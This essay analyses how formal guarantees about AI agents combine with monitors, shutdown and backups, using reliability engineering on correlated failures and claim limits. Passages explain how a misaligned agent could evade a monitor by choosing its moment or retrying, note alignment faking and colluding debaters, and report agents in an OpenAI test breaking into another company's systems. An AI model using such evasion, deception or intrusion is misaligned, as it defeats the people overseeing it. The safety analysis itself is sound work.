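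The same update explains why the need is growing. Developers currently learn a lot from a model's outputs and the reasoning it writes down before answering, but these may become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops, and that people don't yet understand the limits of many newer ones.

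An undetected error in a proof about an agent's goals could easily leave a severe, undiscovered flaw in those goals that affects the agent's behaviour across most situations. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have such a flaw. If one did, the company thinks its protections would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, compared with "likely" for flaws it already knows about.

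### When there is no safe state

Safe states are easy to define for simple machines, but even a thermostat that switches off the heating in January may let the pipes freeze. A car can pull over, but an aircraft can fly straight and level only for a while before someone has to land it.

For an agent with an open-ended task, there may be no safe state. Suppose the hospital agent has been assigning beds, ordering medicines and planning operations for five years. Stopping it would prevent further false registrations, but could leave patients without treatment. If the staff who used to do this work have left, nobody can take over quickly. The hospital could have stopped the agent safely when it was first introduced, but lost that option without anyone deciding to give it up.

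A team can prevent this by maintaining its ability to work in the safe state. The hospital could run its wards without the agent for one day a month, keep enough trained staff, and delay any expansion of the agent's duties until it has rehearsed the handover. This is expensive, and will look wasteful as long as the agent works well. But if a rehearsal fails, the hospital finds out while the agent is still behaving normally that it can no longer safely switch the agent off.

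Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. Some actions, such as releasing a private document or a dangerous virus, do their harm before any monitor could react, so they have to be checked before the agent takes them.

### False alarms and missing alarms

Even with a good monitor, the people who respond to its alarms can be a weak point. Suppose one in every 10,000 actions is harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. On a day with 10,000 actions, it flags an average of about 100 harmless actions and 0.9 harmful ones. Someone who dismisses every alarm without reading it will be right more than 99% of the time. The same problem occurs in hospitals, where staff learn to ignore the constant beeping of bedside monitors.

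A supervisor can test whether reviewers are still paying attention by inserting harmful plans that the system will never carry out and counting how many they approve. Falling review times are another warning sign. Fewer false alarms would help reviewers stay attentive, but a monitor that flags less will usually miss more real problems, as in the example of the aggressive drivers.

Sometimes nobody has turned the monitor on. In July 2026, AI agents in a test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier if it had been running, according to the OpenAI report quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026).

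Ammann's programme originally hoped for an international consensus that powerful AI should run only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks it against agreed safety specifications. By May 2026, the programme considered a timely consensus less likely and had turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, although nobody had shown that a gatekeeper couldn't work. An auditor should therefore count only the protections that are running today.

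### Restricting a much more capable agent

Developers tune their protections to the agents they already have. A monitor that caught 95% of the planted faults in last year's model might catch far fewer in this year's, and its records would then show fewer problems because it had missed more of them. Developers therefore need to retest the monitor whenever they test a new model.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a capable agent with a wrong goal has a reason to get around whatever limits it. They add that people can block only the routes they think of, and a smarter agent may find strategies beyond their experience and imagination, far stranger than the circuit that turned its own board into a radio. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, similarly warns in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies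 accountable* (2026) that within a couple of years there may be AI agents smarter than any human, with "capabilities we can’t effectively constrain".

One reply is that the protections only have to hold long enough for people to discover what is wrong with the agent and correct it. If the protections have a 2% chance of failing each month, they have a 96% chance of lasting two months, a 78% chance of lasting a year and a 9% chance of lasting ten years. They are useful if the team can find and fix a serious flaw within two months, but probably not if the flaw stays hidden for ten years.

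I find this reply convincing for agents about as capable as the people overseeing them, but much less convincing for agents that are far more capable.

The calculation assumes a constant monthly risk, but the risk would rise with every improvement in the agent, and a sufficiently capable agent might get past the protections on the first day. The reply also works only if the first failures are small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from.

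People might use the time to ask the restricted agent for help, which Soares and Fallenstein think is reasonable for some work. An agent with a wrong goal would still have good reason to improve its own vision or language, so people could delegate research on those. They couldn't safely delegate research on making agents accept correction, because an agent that gains from deceiving its programmers would gain most from deceiving them about that. People would have to do much of this work themselves, and Benton thinks competition pushes every leading AI company to spend too little on it.

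## Calculating what the proof and the backups give together

Suppose a team has a proof about its agent's goals, an agent that accepts shutdown and a separate monitor. The team can calculate the remaining risk by multiplying the three failure rates only if one failure doesn't make the others more likely, which is rarely true. If it were true and each failed 1% of the time, all three would fail together once in a million times. Engineers have worked since the 1980s on how to calculate the risk when failures are linked, mostly for aircraft and nuclear reactors.

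### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose that, according to a guarantee, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That is the chance if the guarantee is sound. To get the overall chance, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the two possibilities together:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

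Say there is a 0.001 chance that the guarantee is flawed, and a 0.1 chance of catastrophe if it is.

1. The sound case contributes 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about 0.000000001.
2. The flawed case contributes 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001.
3. The total is about 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

The real risk is 100,000 times the official figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the proof is flawed. Even if better mathematics cut the official figure to one in a trillion, the total would stay at 1 in 10,000. The team can reduce the total only by making a flaw less likely, through more checking, or less harmful, through fallbacks, and halving either the likelihood or the harm halves the risk.

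Ord and colleagues use a milder example, with 0.001 for both numbers, and still get a risk a thousand times the official one. They think 0.001 is optimistic for the chance of a flaw. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

One of their examples is a safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared it could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into strange matter. Physicists used an argument with about 30 steps to put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the physicists' upper limit on the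 risk.

The argument was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, and nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original, so the conclusion still held, as theorems usually do when mathematicians find a flaw in the proof.

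It helps to break the chance of a flaw into parts. Ord and colleagues separate an argument's background theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations. For a guarantee about an AI, suppose the specification has a 90% chance of being right, the world model has a 95% chance of being adequate if the specification is right, and the machine-checked proof has a 99.99% chance of being correct. The chance that the guarantee is sound is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9999, or about 85.5%. Making the proof perfect would add less than a hundredth of a percentage point to that chance.

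When the estimated risk is one in a billion, doubt about the argument behind it should raise the estimate, because almost any other figure is higher. The possibility that a flawed argument overestimates the risk would be a good objection if the estimate were 30%. Even with a lot of doubt about this reasoning, the risk remains far above the official estimate. If there were a 90% chance that the official one in a billion is right and only a 10% chance that 1 in 10,000 is right, the overall figure would be about 1 in 100,000.

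### Small risks over many steps

A guarantee can also stop being true while the agent is running. If the risk of the world model going wrong is *ε* per step, Dalrymple and colleagues' formula gives it at least a (1 − *ε*)ⁿ chance of staying right for *n* steps. With an *ε* of 0.00001, the chance of it staying right for 10,000 steps is at least 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%.

An agent that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in less than three hours. After a full day the lower limit is 42%, and after a week it is about 0.2%. To keep the limit at 90% for a week, the team would need *ε* below about one in six million.

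Only risks that arise anew at each step build up like this. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that the world model was wrong from the beginning because its makers misunderstood how people would react to the agent. The model then has a 90% chance of being right, whether the agent runs for one step or a million. Shorter runs don't make such a mistake less likely, but they may let people notice it before it has done much harm.

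### Why failure rates don't simply multiply

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to get very reliable software by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on each output. The method depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

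Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more. Six versions never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, including two tests on which eight versions failed.

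The programmers had made the same mistakes without copying. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and some programs from different universities shared faults.

The correct formula for two layers, A and B, has an extra term:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance

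The *covariance* measures how much more often the two fail together than they would if their failures were independent. In the experiment's million tests, version 8 failed 323 times and version 20 failed 936 times, including every time version 8 failed. The chance of a joint failure was therefore 0.000323. If the failures had been independent, it would have been 0.000323 × 0.000936, or about 0.0000003, which is about a thousand times smaller. Nearly all of the chance of a joint failure was covariance.

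Two layers can have a large covariance even if their makers never meet, because some occasions are harder than others. Suppose 1% of occasions are hard, and each layer fails on 10% of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each layer then has a failure rate of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. But if the layers fail independently on hard occasions, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of them, so the true joint rate is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. The second layer is well worth having, but it makes the system ten times safer than one layer alone, rather than the thousand times implied by multiplying the failure rates.

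AI-written programs behave much like the students' programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same task to AI coding agents from several companies and kept the 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. It didn't cut the worst case further because many programs made the same geometrical mistake about circles, and a vote can't correct an error that most of the group shares.

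In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found the same with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs gave 44% of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model wrote all five. The shortfall may grow, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable.

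Safety layers around AI agents also tend to miss the same dangerous actions when the layers are alike. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The combined miss rate for a judge and a fixed set of rules was close to the product of their separate rates, but nobody in the test was trying to get past both.

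### A simple component that may be perfect

Covariance is very hard to measure for rare failures. Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, had two protection systems, either of which could shut down the reactor. The primary system ran on about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody expected it to be free of faults. It was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 *demands*, the occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system was hard-wired without software and did much less, so it might have had no design faults.

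Bev Littlewood was one of the people who had to assess this arrangement, and the work led to a theorem. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a component *perfect* if it will never fail in a way that matters, however long it runs. Let *p*A be the probability that the complicated layer A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*B the probability that the simple layer B is imperfect.

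1. The system fails only if A and B both fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails whenever A does. The chance of system failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. That equals P(A fails if B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).
4. Once we know *p*A, learning that B has a fault somewhere tells us nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. So P(A fails if B is imperfect) is just *p*A.
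5. The chance of system failure is therefore at most *p*A × *p*B.

We can multiply the probabilities here because B's imperfection is a property of B as a whole and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. The trouble with two fallible layers was that both tended to fail on hard demands. In this proof B gets no credit for handling easy demands, so it doesn't matter which demands are hard.

As Littlewood and Rushby point out, a valid proof doesn't make a component perfect in this sense. The probability that B is imperfect has to account for every way its guarantee could fail, from a wrong specification to a bad compiler.

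B must also cover the same dangers as A. According to Hansard (1989), the record of debates in the British Parliament, Sizewell B's primary system was meant to protect against all faults and the secondary system only against "the less unlikely" ones. Only the primary system covered the rarest faults, so the chance of failure for those was *p*A.

### Adding the common causes

Nobody knows *p*A and *p*B exactly, and our uncertainty about one is usually tied to our uncertainty about the other. Suppose we think it equally likely that a project was careful, with *p*A = 0.0002 and *p*B = 0.002, or careless, with *p*A = 0.0018 and *p*B = 0.018. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, and their product is 0.00001. But if we multiply *p*A by *p*B in each case and then average the results, we get about 0.000016, because both probabilities are higher when the project was careless.

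Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for anything that could defeat both layers, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared sensor. They assume that if there is such a common cause, the system is certain to fail. If PA and PB are our best estimates for the two layers, the chance of failure is at most

C + PA × PB

With PA = 0.001, PB = 0.01 and C = 0.00001, the bound is 0.00001 + 0.00001 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. Now suppose engineers built both layers from the same specification, which has a 1% chance of leaving out something vital. C is then 0.01, and the bound rises to 0.01001. Making layer A ten times more reliable would reduce it only to 0.010001.

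At Sizewell B, too, common failures rather than random ones limited the reliability that engineers could claim for the two systems, according to Daly and Orme (1992) in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*.

Common causes can be hard to see in a design. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer that controlled fuel transfers was producing the right commands but could no longer send them. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer was programmed to disregard its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers were mistaken about how to tell whether a fuel computer was healthy, and this one mistake disabled both the fuel system and its alarm.

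For an AI agent, an auditor can estimate C from the assumptions that the protections share. If the failure of one assumption would defeat all the protections, C includes the full probability of that failure. For example, if the proof about the agent's goals and the proof that it accepts shutdown use the same decision theory, and we think there is a 5% chance that this theory is badly wrong, then C for that pair is at least 0.05.

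Backups can also do harm by acting when they shouldn't. In 1997 an American Airlines A300 was stalling repeatedly and rolling so fast that a monitor treated the sensor readings as a computer fault. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add the expected loss from false alarms to the total. Suppose a backup for the hospital agent cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.001 to 0.00002, and a disaster causes a loss of 1,000 units. The backup then prevents an average loss of 0.98 units a year. If it also shuts down a working agent once every ten years, causing a loss of 20 units each time, its false alarms add an average loss of 2 units a year, and it does more harm than good.

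### When the flawed component chooses the moment

Littlewood and Rushby had reactors and aircraft in mind. Applying their theorem to an AI agent goes beyond their paper, and the figures here are only illustrations.

Let B be a verified agent with a 0.01 chance of having a harmful goal despite its guarantee, and let A be a monitor that misses 1 in 1,000 harmful actions. If harmful actions came at random, the bound would be 0.00002, as before. But step 4 of the proof assumes that a flaw in B doesn't change the probability that A will fail on a given occasion. This is safe to assume about a reactor, because the timing of a pipe break doesn't depend on how well the software is working, whereas an agent with a harmful goal might well wait to act until the monitor is most likely to miss it.

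Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) explain the assumption with two urns in a paper on pairs of layers where one is almost perfect. The first urn contains a ball for every possible demand, black if A would fail on it. The second contains a ball for every program that B's makers might have written. Someone draws one ball from each without looking. If the program drawn from the second urn is a capable agent with a bad goal, it can look into the first urn and pick out a black ball.

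If the agent can predict which actions the monitor will miss, A fails almost surely whenever B is flawed. The bound is then 0.00001 + 1 × 0.01, or about 0.01, and the monitor adds almost nothing. Partial knowledge also does a lot of damage:

| Situation | Chance that A fails if B is flawed | C | Upper limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions come at random | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
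| The agent can find actions that the monitor misses 20% of the time | 0.2 | 0.00001 | 0.00201 |
| The agent knows exactly what the monitor misses | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.01001 |
| Harmful actions come at random, but both layers share a doubtful specification | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01001 |

Even an agent that knows nothing about the monitor can get past it by trying repeatedly. If the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 harmful actions, an agent that makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If people shut the agent down for good the first time they catch it, that chance falls to 0.1%, because its first attempt has to succeed. What people do after an alarm can therefore matter more than the monitor's accuracy.

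The combined risk is lower if the outside layer is also simple enough to be perfect. Suppose there is a 0.01 chance that the agent has a harmful goal and a 0.01 chance that a physical cut-off switch has any weakness. An agent can't choose a good moment to attack a switch with no weaknesses, so harm requires both a harmful agent and a weak switch. If the two faults have no common cause, the chance of harm is at most 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, however clever the agent is.

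This works only for protections that could plausibly have no weaknesses. A monitor that tries to recognise every kind of harmful action surely has some, so its chance of imperfection is close to 1 and it barely lowers the bound. The cut-off switch also has to stay perfect, so the figure of 0.01 has to include any chance that the agent persuades a maintenance worker to rewire it.

### Which alignment techniques fail together

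Developers of today's AI systems have no proofs to combine, but they combine several training methods, hoping that each will catch what the others miss. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how often one condition would cause several of these methods to fail. To show why this matters, they give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

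They compare seven techniques against seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in capability or an AI that learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals. The cheapest techniques are training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. These three share nearly all their weaknesses. They all start from the same kind of pretrained network and rely on answers being easier to judge than to produce.

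Other techniques complement each other better. In *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. This might expose a deceptive AI, but it fails if the debaters collude. *Representation engineering* finds and changes the internal signals associated with concepts such as honesty. Collusion doesn't affect it, but an AI that learned to deceive early enough might evade it. Dung and Mai therefore suggest combining the two, if they turn out to be compatible. Nearly every technique on their list would be likely to fail if AIs applied the wrong lesson from training to new situations.

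Dung and Mai reached these judgements by reasoning about each technique and call them exploratory, so the judgements are weaker evidence than Knight and Leveson's million tests. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and safety testing, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently. They don't treat proof as an exception, partly because a provably safe system may perform too badly for anyone to use it.

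A developer can apply the main recommendation without knowing exact probabilities. If the existing protections share a weakness that has a 5% chance of being real, adding another protection with the same weakness leaves at least a 5% risk of failure, however good it is otherwise. Adding a protection that lacks the weakness but works only half the time would cut the risk from that weakness to 2.5%.

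### Whether anyone can estimate these numbers

All these formulas need probabilities, and testing can't supply the smallest ones. Aviation rules require the chance of a catastrophic software failure to be below about one in a billion per hour of flight. To support that figure by testing alone, engineers would need roughly three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods can't establish such reliability for any software. They add that running several versions doesn't avoid the problem, because experiments can't show that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

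The probability that a component is imperfect, PB, is even harder to estimate. Littlewood and Rushby think that random testing can support values of PA down to about 0.0001, if the tests match real use. They admit that nobody has experience of assessing PB, and chose 0.01 because it seemed very cautious for a small, thoroughly analysed component. That value would not be cautious for an AI agent, which is neither small nor well understood.

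A long run without failures doesn't show that a program is perfect, because a program with a tiny failure rate will pass the same tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest claiming less than perfection. A reactor might need its protection system twice a year for 50 years. If the system fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, it has a 99% chance of handling all 100 without a failure, which is almost as good as being perfect. To have the same chance, an agent that makes 10,000 risky decisions a day for 50 years would need a much lower failure rate, about 1 in 18 billion.

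According to Littlewood and Rushby, British assessors commonly set a *claim limit*, which is the lowest probability of failure they will accept as a claim about any system, whatever the evidence. It is usually around 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the recommended limit for common-cause failures in civil nuclear systems is 1 in 100,000. Assessors set the limit because they expect always to have some doubt about whether the requirements were right, not because they know the true probability is that high.

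One drawback of claim limits is that they ignore real improvements. If C can't go below 0.00001, no pair of layers can be given a figure of one in a billion, yet Zhao and colleagues mention a reactor design with exactly that figure claimed for its combined safety systems. Littlewood and Rushby leave open whether such claims are suspect or their own method is too crude to assess them. I would be suspicious of such a claim for a new kind of system, because doubts about requirements are greatest where people have the least experience.

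A claim limit for AI guarantees could be a rule that nobody may put the chance of a flaw below, say, 1%. If a flaw had a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, the claimed risk would be at least 1 in 1,000. A developer who wanted to claim a lower risk would have to show that fallbacks reduced that 10%. Developers would therefore have less reason to keep refining a proof that is already the strongest part of the guarantee.

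In a discussion of AI risk and the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues against refusing to use numbers this uncertain.

The engineers who warned against that launch had no large statistical trials to draw on either. According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), when a choice can't be avoided and doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with experts' rough and disputed estimates.

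Rough estimates are better for comparing options than for certifying a system. Suppose experts put the chance of a flaw between 0.001 and 0.1, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw between 0.01 and 0.5. The overall risk is then between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 20, a range far too wide to justify calling the agent safe. But suppose the same experts put C, the risk from common causes, between 0.001 and 0.1, and agree that PA × PB is at most 0.0001. Whichever expert is right, common causes then contribute at least ten times as much risk as everything else, so the team should work on them before improving either layer.

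## Deciding how far to rely on proof and how far on outside measures

Time spent on a formal guarantee is taken from work on monitors, access limits and shutdown drills. A team that puts proof first refuses to run a powerful agent until it has a guarantee, and treats everything else as backup. A team that relies on outside measures runs the agent under restrictions and corrects whatever goes wrong. Most projects would do some of both, so they have to decide which protection to build next and which ones they won't go ahead without.

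### The argument for proof first

In its 2013 post, MIRI wrote that a design proved correct might work, and that one without a proof "definitely won't work". Yudkowsky had already given most of the reasons for this view. He thought that very few possible designs have good goals, so programmers have to aim precisely, and the only way he could see to do that was through self-modifications backed by proofs. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he added that testing can't guarantee that an AI has the right values, and that a single misstep could be fatal. If all this is true, a team can't find a safe design by trial and error, and proof is the most precise tool it has.

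These premises show that nobody could know in advance that an unproved design was safe, but not that it would fail. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before better theory brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The other three quarters stayed up, although their builders couldn't have predicted which ones would. A one in four chance of failure is far too high if failure is permanent, so the premises support waiting for better theory. But engineers developed that theory partly by studying collapsed bridges, and Yudkowsky's premises rule out learning that way.

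A serious flaw might also be harmless because it stops the agent from working at all, or makes it misbehave so obviously that nobody would deploy it. An unproved design is most dangerous when it works well and has a flaw that nobody can see.

MIRI never expected to verify a whole AI system. It suggested that an early system might have several layers, and that only the top layer, which controls the rest, would be built so that people could prove things about it. This makes the task more realistic, but the proof would not cover errors that the lower layers introduce, and those layers might include everything the agent has learned about the world.

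### Whether stating the assumptions helps

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the common objection to proof, that the world is too complicated to model, would count against every safety strategy. A team that relies on a monitor assumes that future harmful actions will resemble the ones it tested, and a team that relies on human approval assumes that reviewers will understand the plans. Any of these assumptions can be false, but a team that writes a formal world model at least has to state its assumptions.

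Regulators can challenge a proof's stated assumptions, as regulators of other dangerous industries do, and companies or countries that distrust each other can check the same proof. A good specification can also be reused, so the cost of verifying each new system should fall, whereas a developer has to pay for thorough testing every time.

Every strategy needs assumptions, but some need far fewer than others. Relying on an unplugged network cable requires assuming that the agent has no other connection, while relying on a proof that an agent won't harm the economy requires assuming that an entire model of the economy is correct. Writing that model down makes it easier to criticise, but doesn't make it more likely to be true.

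Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if the danger from AI is real, accurate world models must be possible. They reason that the most worrying systems are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require an accurate picture of the world. This argument would be more powerful than the previous one if it worked.

However, an agent needs less foresight than a proof requires, because it can correct its plan as it goes. A burglar who finds one window locked can try the next, but a proof that nobody can get in has to cover every window. People may also be unable to read the agent's picture of the world. And if they need a very capable AI to build the world model for them, the model may not be ready before such an AI is already dangerous.

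### Whether the theory will describe real agents

MIRI called its work on decision theory, self-trust and related problems *highly reliable agent design*. The reasoning is that people who don't understand how an agent should reason will make many small mistakes in designing one, and some will be disastrous. Similarly, in the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This looked like a detail, but it has caused security holes ever since.

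The main doubt is whether such a theory would describe the agents that companies build. AIXI, the best-known complete theory of an ideal agent, assumes unlimited computing power, and engineers have rarely used it to find or fix a fault in a working system. A theory can be correct about ideal reasoners and still not help with a trained network, because the approximations needed to apply it may lose the properties that made it attractive.

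A rival approach is for an AI to learn to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Even an AI with only a rough idea of what people want could work out that they would like it to ask before doing anything drastic, and their answers would improve its idea. This approach tolerates more error than a formal theory, which fails if researchers overlook one essential problem. But it still relies on the AI's rough idea including the fact that people want to be able to correct it.

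Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that a mature theory of ideal agents would make the first very capable systems much safer, if nobody had a better method. The funder also thinks there is a 50% chance that learning from people will work well enough to make the theory unnecessary. The chance that the theory is both needed and successful is then about 10%. That would justify supporting some of this research, especially if few others are doing it, but it would not justify neglecting monitoring.

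MIRI's defenders can answer that basic theory often turns out to be useful in ways nobody planned. Modern AI relies heavily on probability theory and the theory of computation, though few engineers derive their systems from axioms. This is a good argument for doing the research, but a weaker one for requiring a proof before going ahead, because that requires the theory to apply to the particular agent.

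### Proofs about bodies, societies and machines

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on part of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that its design was free of certain bugs, but the landing could still have failed for other reasons. By one estimate, software and programming faults account for about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions. If a mission has a 50% chance of failing, a perfect proof about its software would reduce that to roughly 40%.

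The problem gets worse when the specification involves people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using proofs to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that no laboratory makes a dangerous virus. To predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, someone would have to simulate the person. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, which has about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.

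Engineers could also use a cautious rule instead of an exact prediction. A screening program could reject every sequence that shares a long enough stretch with a known pathogen, and engineers could prove that it never accepts such a sequence. It would reject some harmless orders and miss a virus unlike any known one. Dalrymple and colleagues would model human behaviour with similar caution, but this can leave few guarantees that engineers can prove. For example, if the model assumes that pedestrians may step into the road at any moment, engineers can't prove that a moving car won't hit one.

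Supporters of provable safety reply that engineers can design new systems that are easy to verify, so they don't have to verify existing ones. Supporters also say engineers can concentrate on the infrastructure an AI would have to attack or use, such as chips, encryption and networks.

This reply works well for a system's own security. A proof that no message can make a program reveal its encryption key covers only that program and a defined class of attackers. It's much harder to prove that a program will never harm anything else. For example, an ordinary series of requests might trigger an undiscovered bug in a stranger's database, and nobody can write a specification of every such bug.

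The most convincing proofs may be about outside measures rather than about the agent. The microkernel seL4, the small core of an operating system, has a machine-checked proof. Ammann cites a project by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which similar components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. A team could use such a component to keep an agent away from its monitor without knowing anything about the agent's goals.

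### A goal that is nearly right

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that an agent that maximises a supposedly correct goal is dangerous if the goal is even slightly wrong. Suppose a hospital ward has ten duties and somebody writes a goal that lists only nine. A human manager with that list would probably keep doing the tenth out of habit, but a maximiser would move every hour spent on it to the other nine, and the tenth duty would not get done at all.

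The objection is an especially serious problem for a proof-first approach because an agent that provably chooses correctly is better at maximising its goal. If the goal is wrong, the agent lacks the inefficiency that might have limited the damage.

Karnofsky and MIRI also disagreed about strategy. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records a meeting he called because he often criticised MIRI's strategy without knowing what it was. Yudkowsky told him that civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem by itself, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it", beginning with people who could map out the theoretical problems. On that view, MIRI couldn't assume that anyone else would supply the outside measures.

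Dalrymple and colleagues avoid part of Karnofsky's objection by proving that a system stays within a limit, rather than that it maximises something. They require a safety specification that the system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to do more once it has. For example, the specification could be "at most one wrong prescription in 10,000" rather than "as few wrong prescriptions as possible". An agent could still meet the limit in an extreme way, such as by refusing to prescribe anything.

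Wei Dai's objection in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013) is about where a correct goal would come from. An AI meant to shape the entire future would need to know what is valuable, which depends on moral philosophy, which in turn depends on unsettled questions about consciousness and much else. It would also need the right decision theory, or it might go on making the same mistakes forever. Dai considers three ways to build one:

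- **Settle the philosophy first and write the answers into the AI.** The builders would have to anticipate every philosophical problem the AI will ever face. Dai points out that philosophers have worked on some of the known ones for centuries.
- **Have the AI use human philosophers as a "black box".** It would consult their minds without anyone understanding how philosophy works. Dai worries that the AI would have to become extremely powerful before it could get its answers, so nobody could test the arrangement safely, and it might cause a disaster in the meantime.
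- **Turn philosophy itself into an algorithm.** Dai finds this the most promising, mainly because so few people have tried it that nobody has shown it to be too hard. He sees no visible progress either.

He concludes that people probably can't solve these problems with high confidence until they become considerably smarter, and would rather work on that first.

A commenter replied that builders could postpone nearly all the philosophy. The AI's goal would refer to a program containing simulated human researchers, and the AI would protect that program until the researchers had worked out what to do. People could test the simulations separately and test the AI on simpler programs with known results. The commenter admitted that a mistake in the AI's decision theory would be harder to catch. Dai also accepted an argument that cruder brain-inspired AI would probably arrive before accurate simulations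 of people, in which case this plan would come too late.

None of this counts against a proof that a file-compression program returns the original file. Dai distinguishes between preventing a particular AI from causing a disaster and building one that makes the whole future go as well as possible. His objection is stronger for AIs with broader tasks, so a team that wants to use proofs has a reason to keep the task narrow.

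### The argument that safety measures make things worse

Relying on backups has its own critics. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her to climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so anyone who gives it to her may turn a broken ankle into a death. They think that safety measures for AI could be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

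1. A serious AI failure, which they define as one that kills at least 10,000 people, will happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect at the first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Safety measures can raise the expected number of deaths even if they will probably prevent a failure, because a failure they only delay may do more damage. Suppose that without safety measures the first failure would come in two years and kill 10,000 people, and that the possible damage grows tenfold every two years. If safety measures delayed the failure by four years, it would kill a million people. Even if they also had a 90% chance of preventing it altogether, the expected number of deaths would be 100,000, ten times higher than without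 them.

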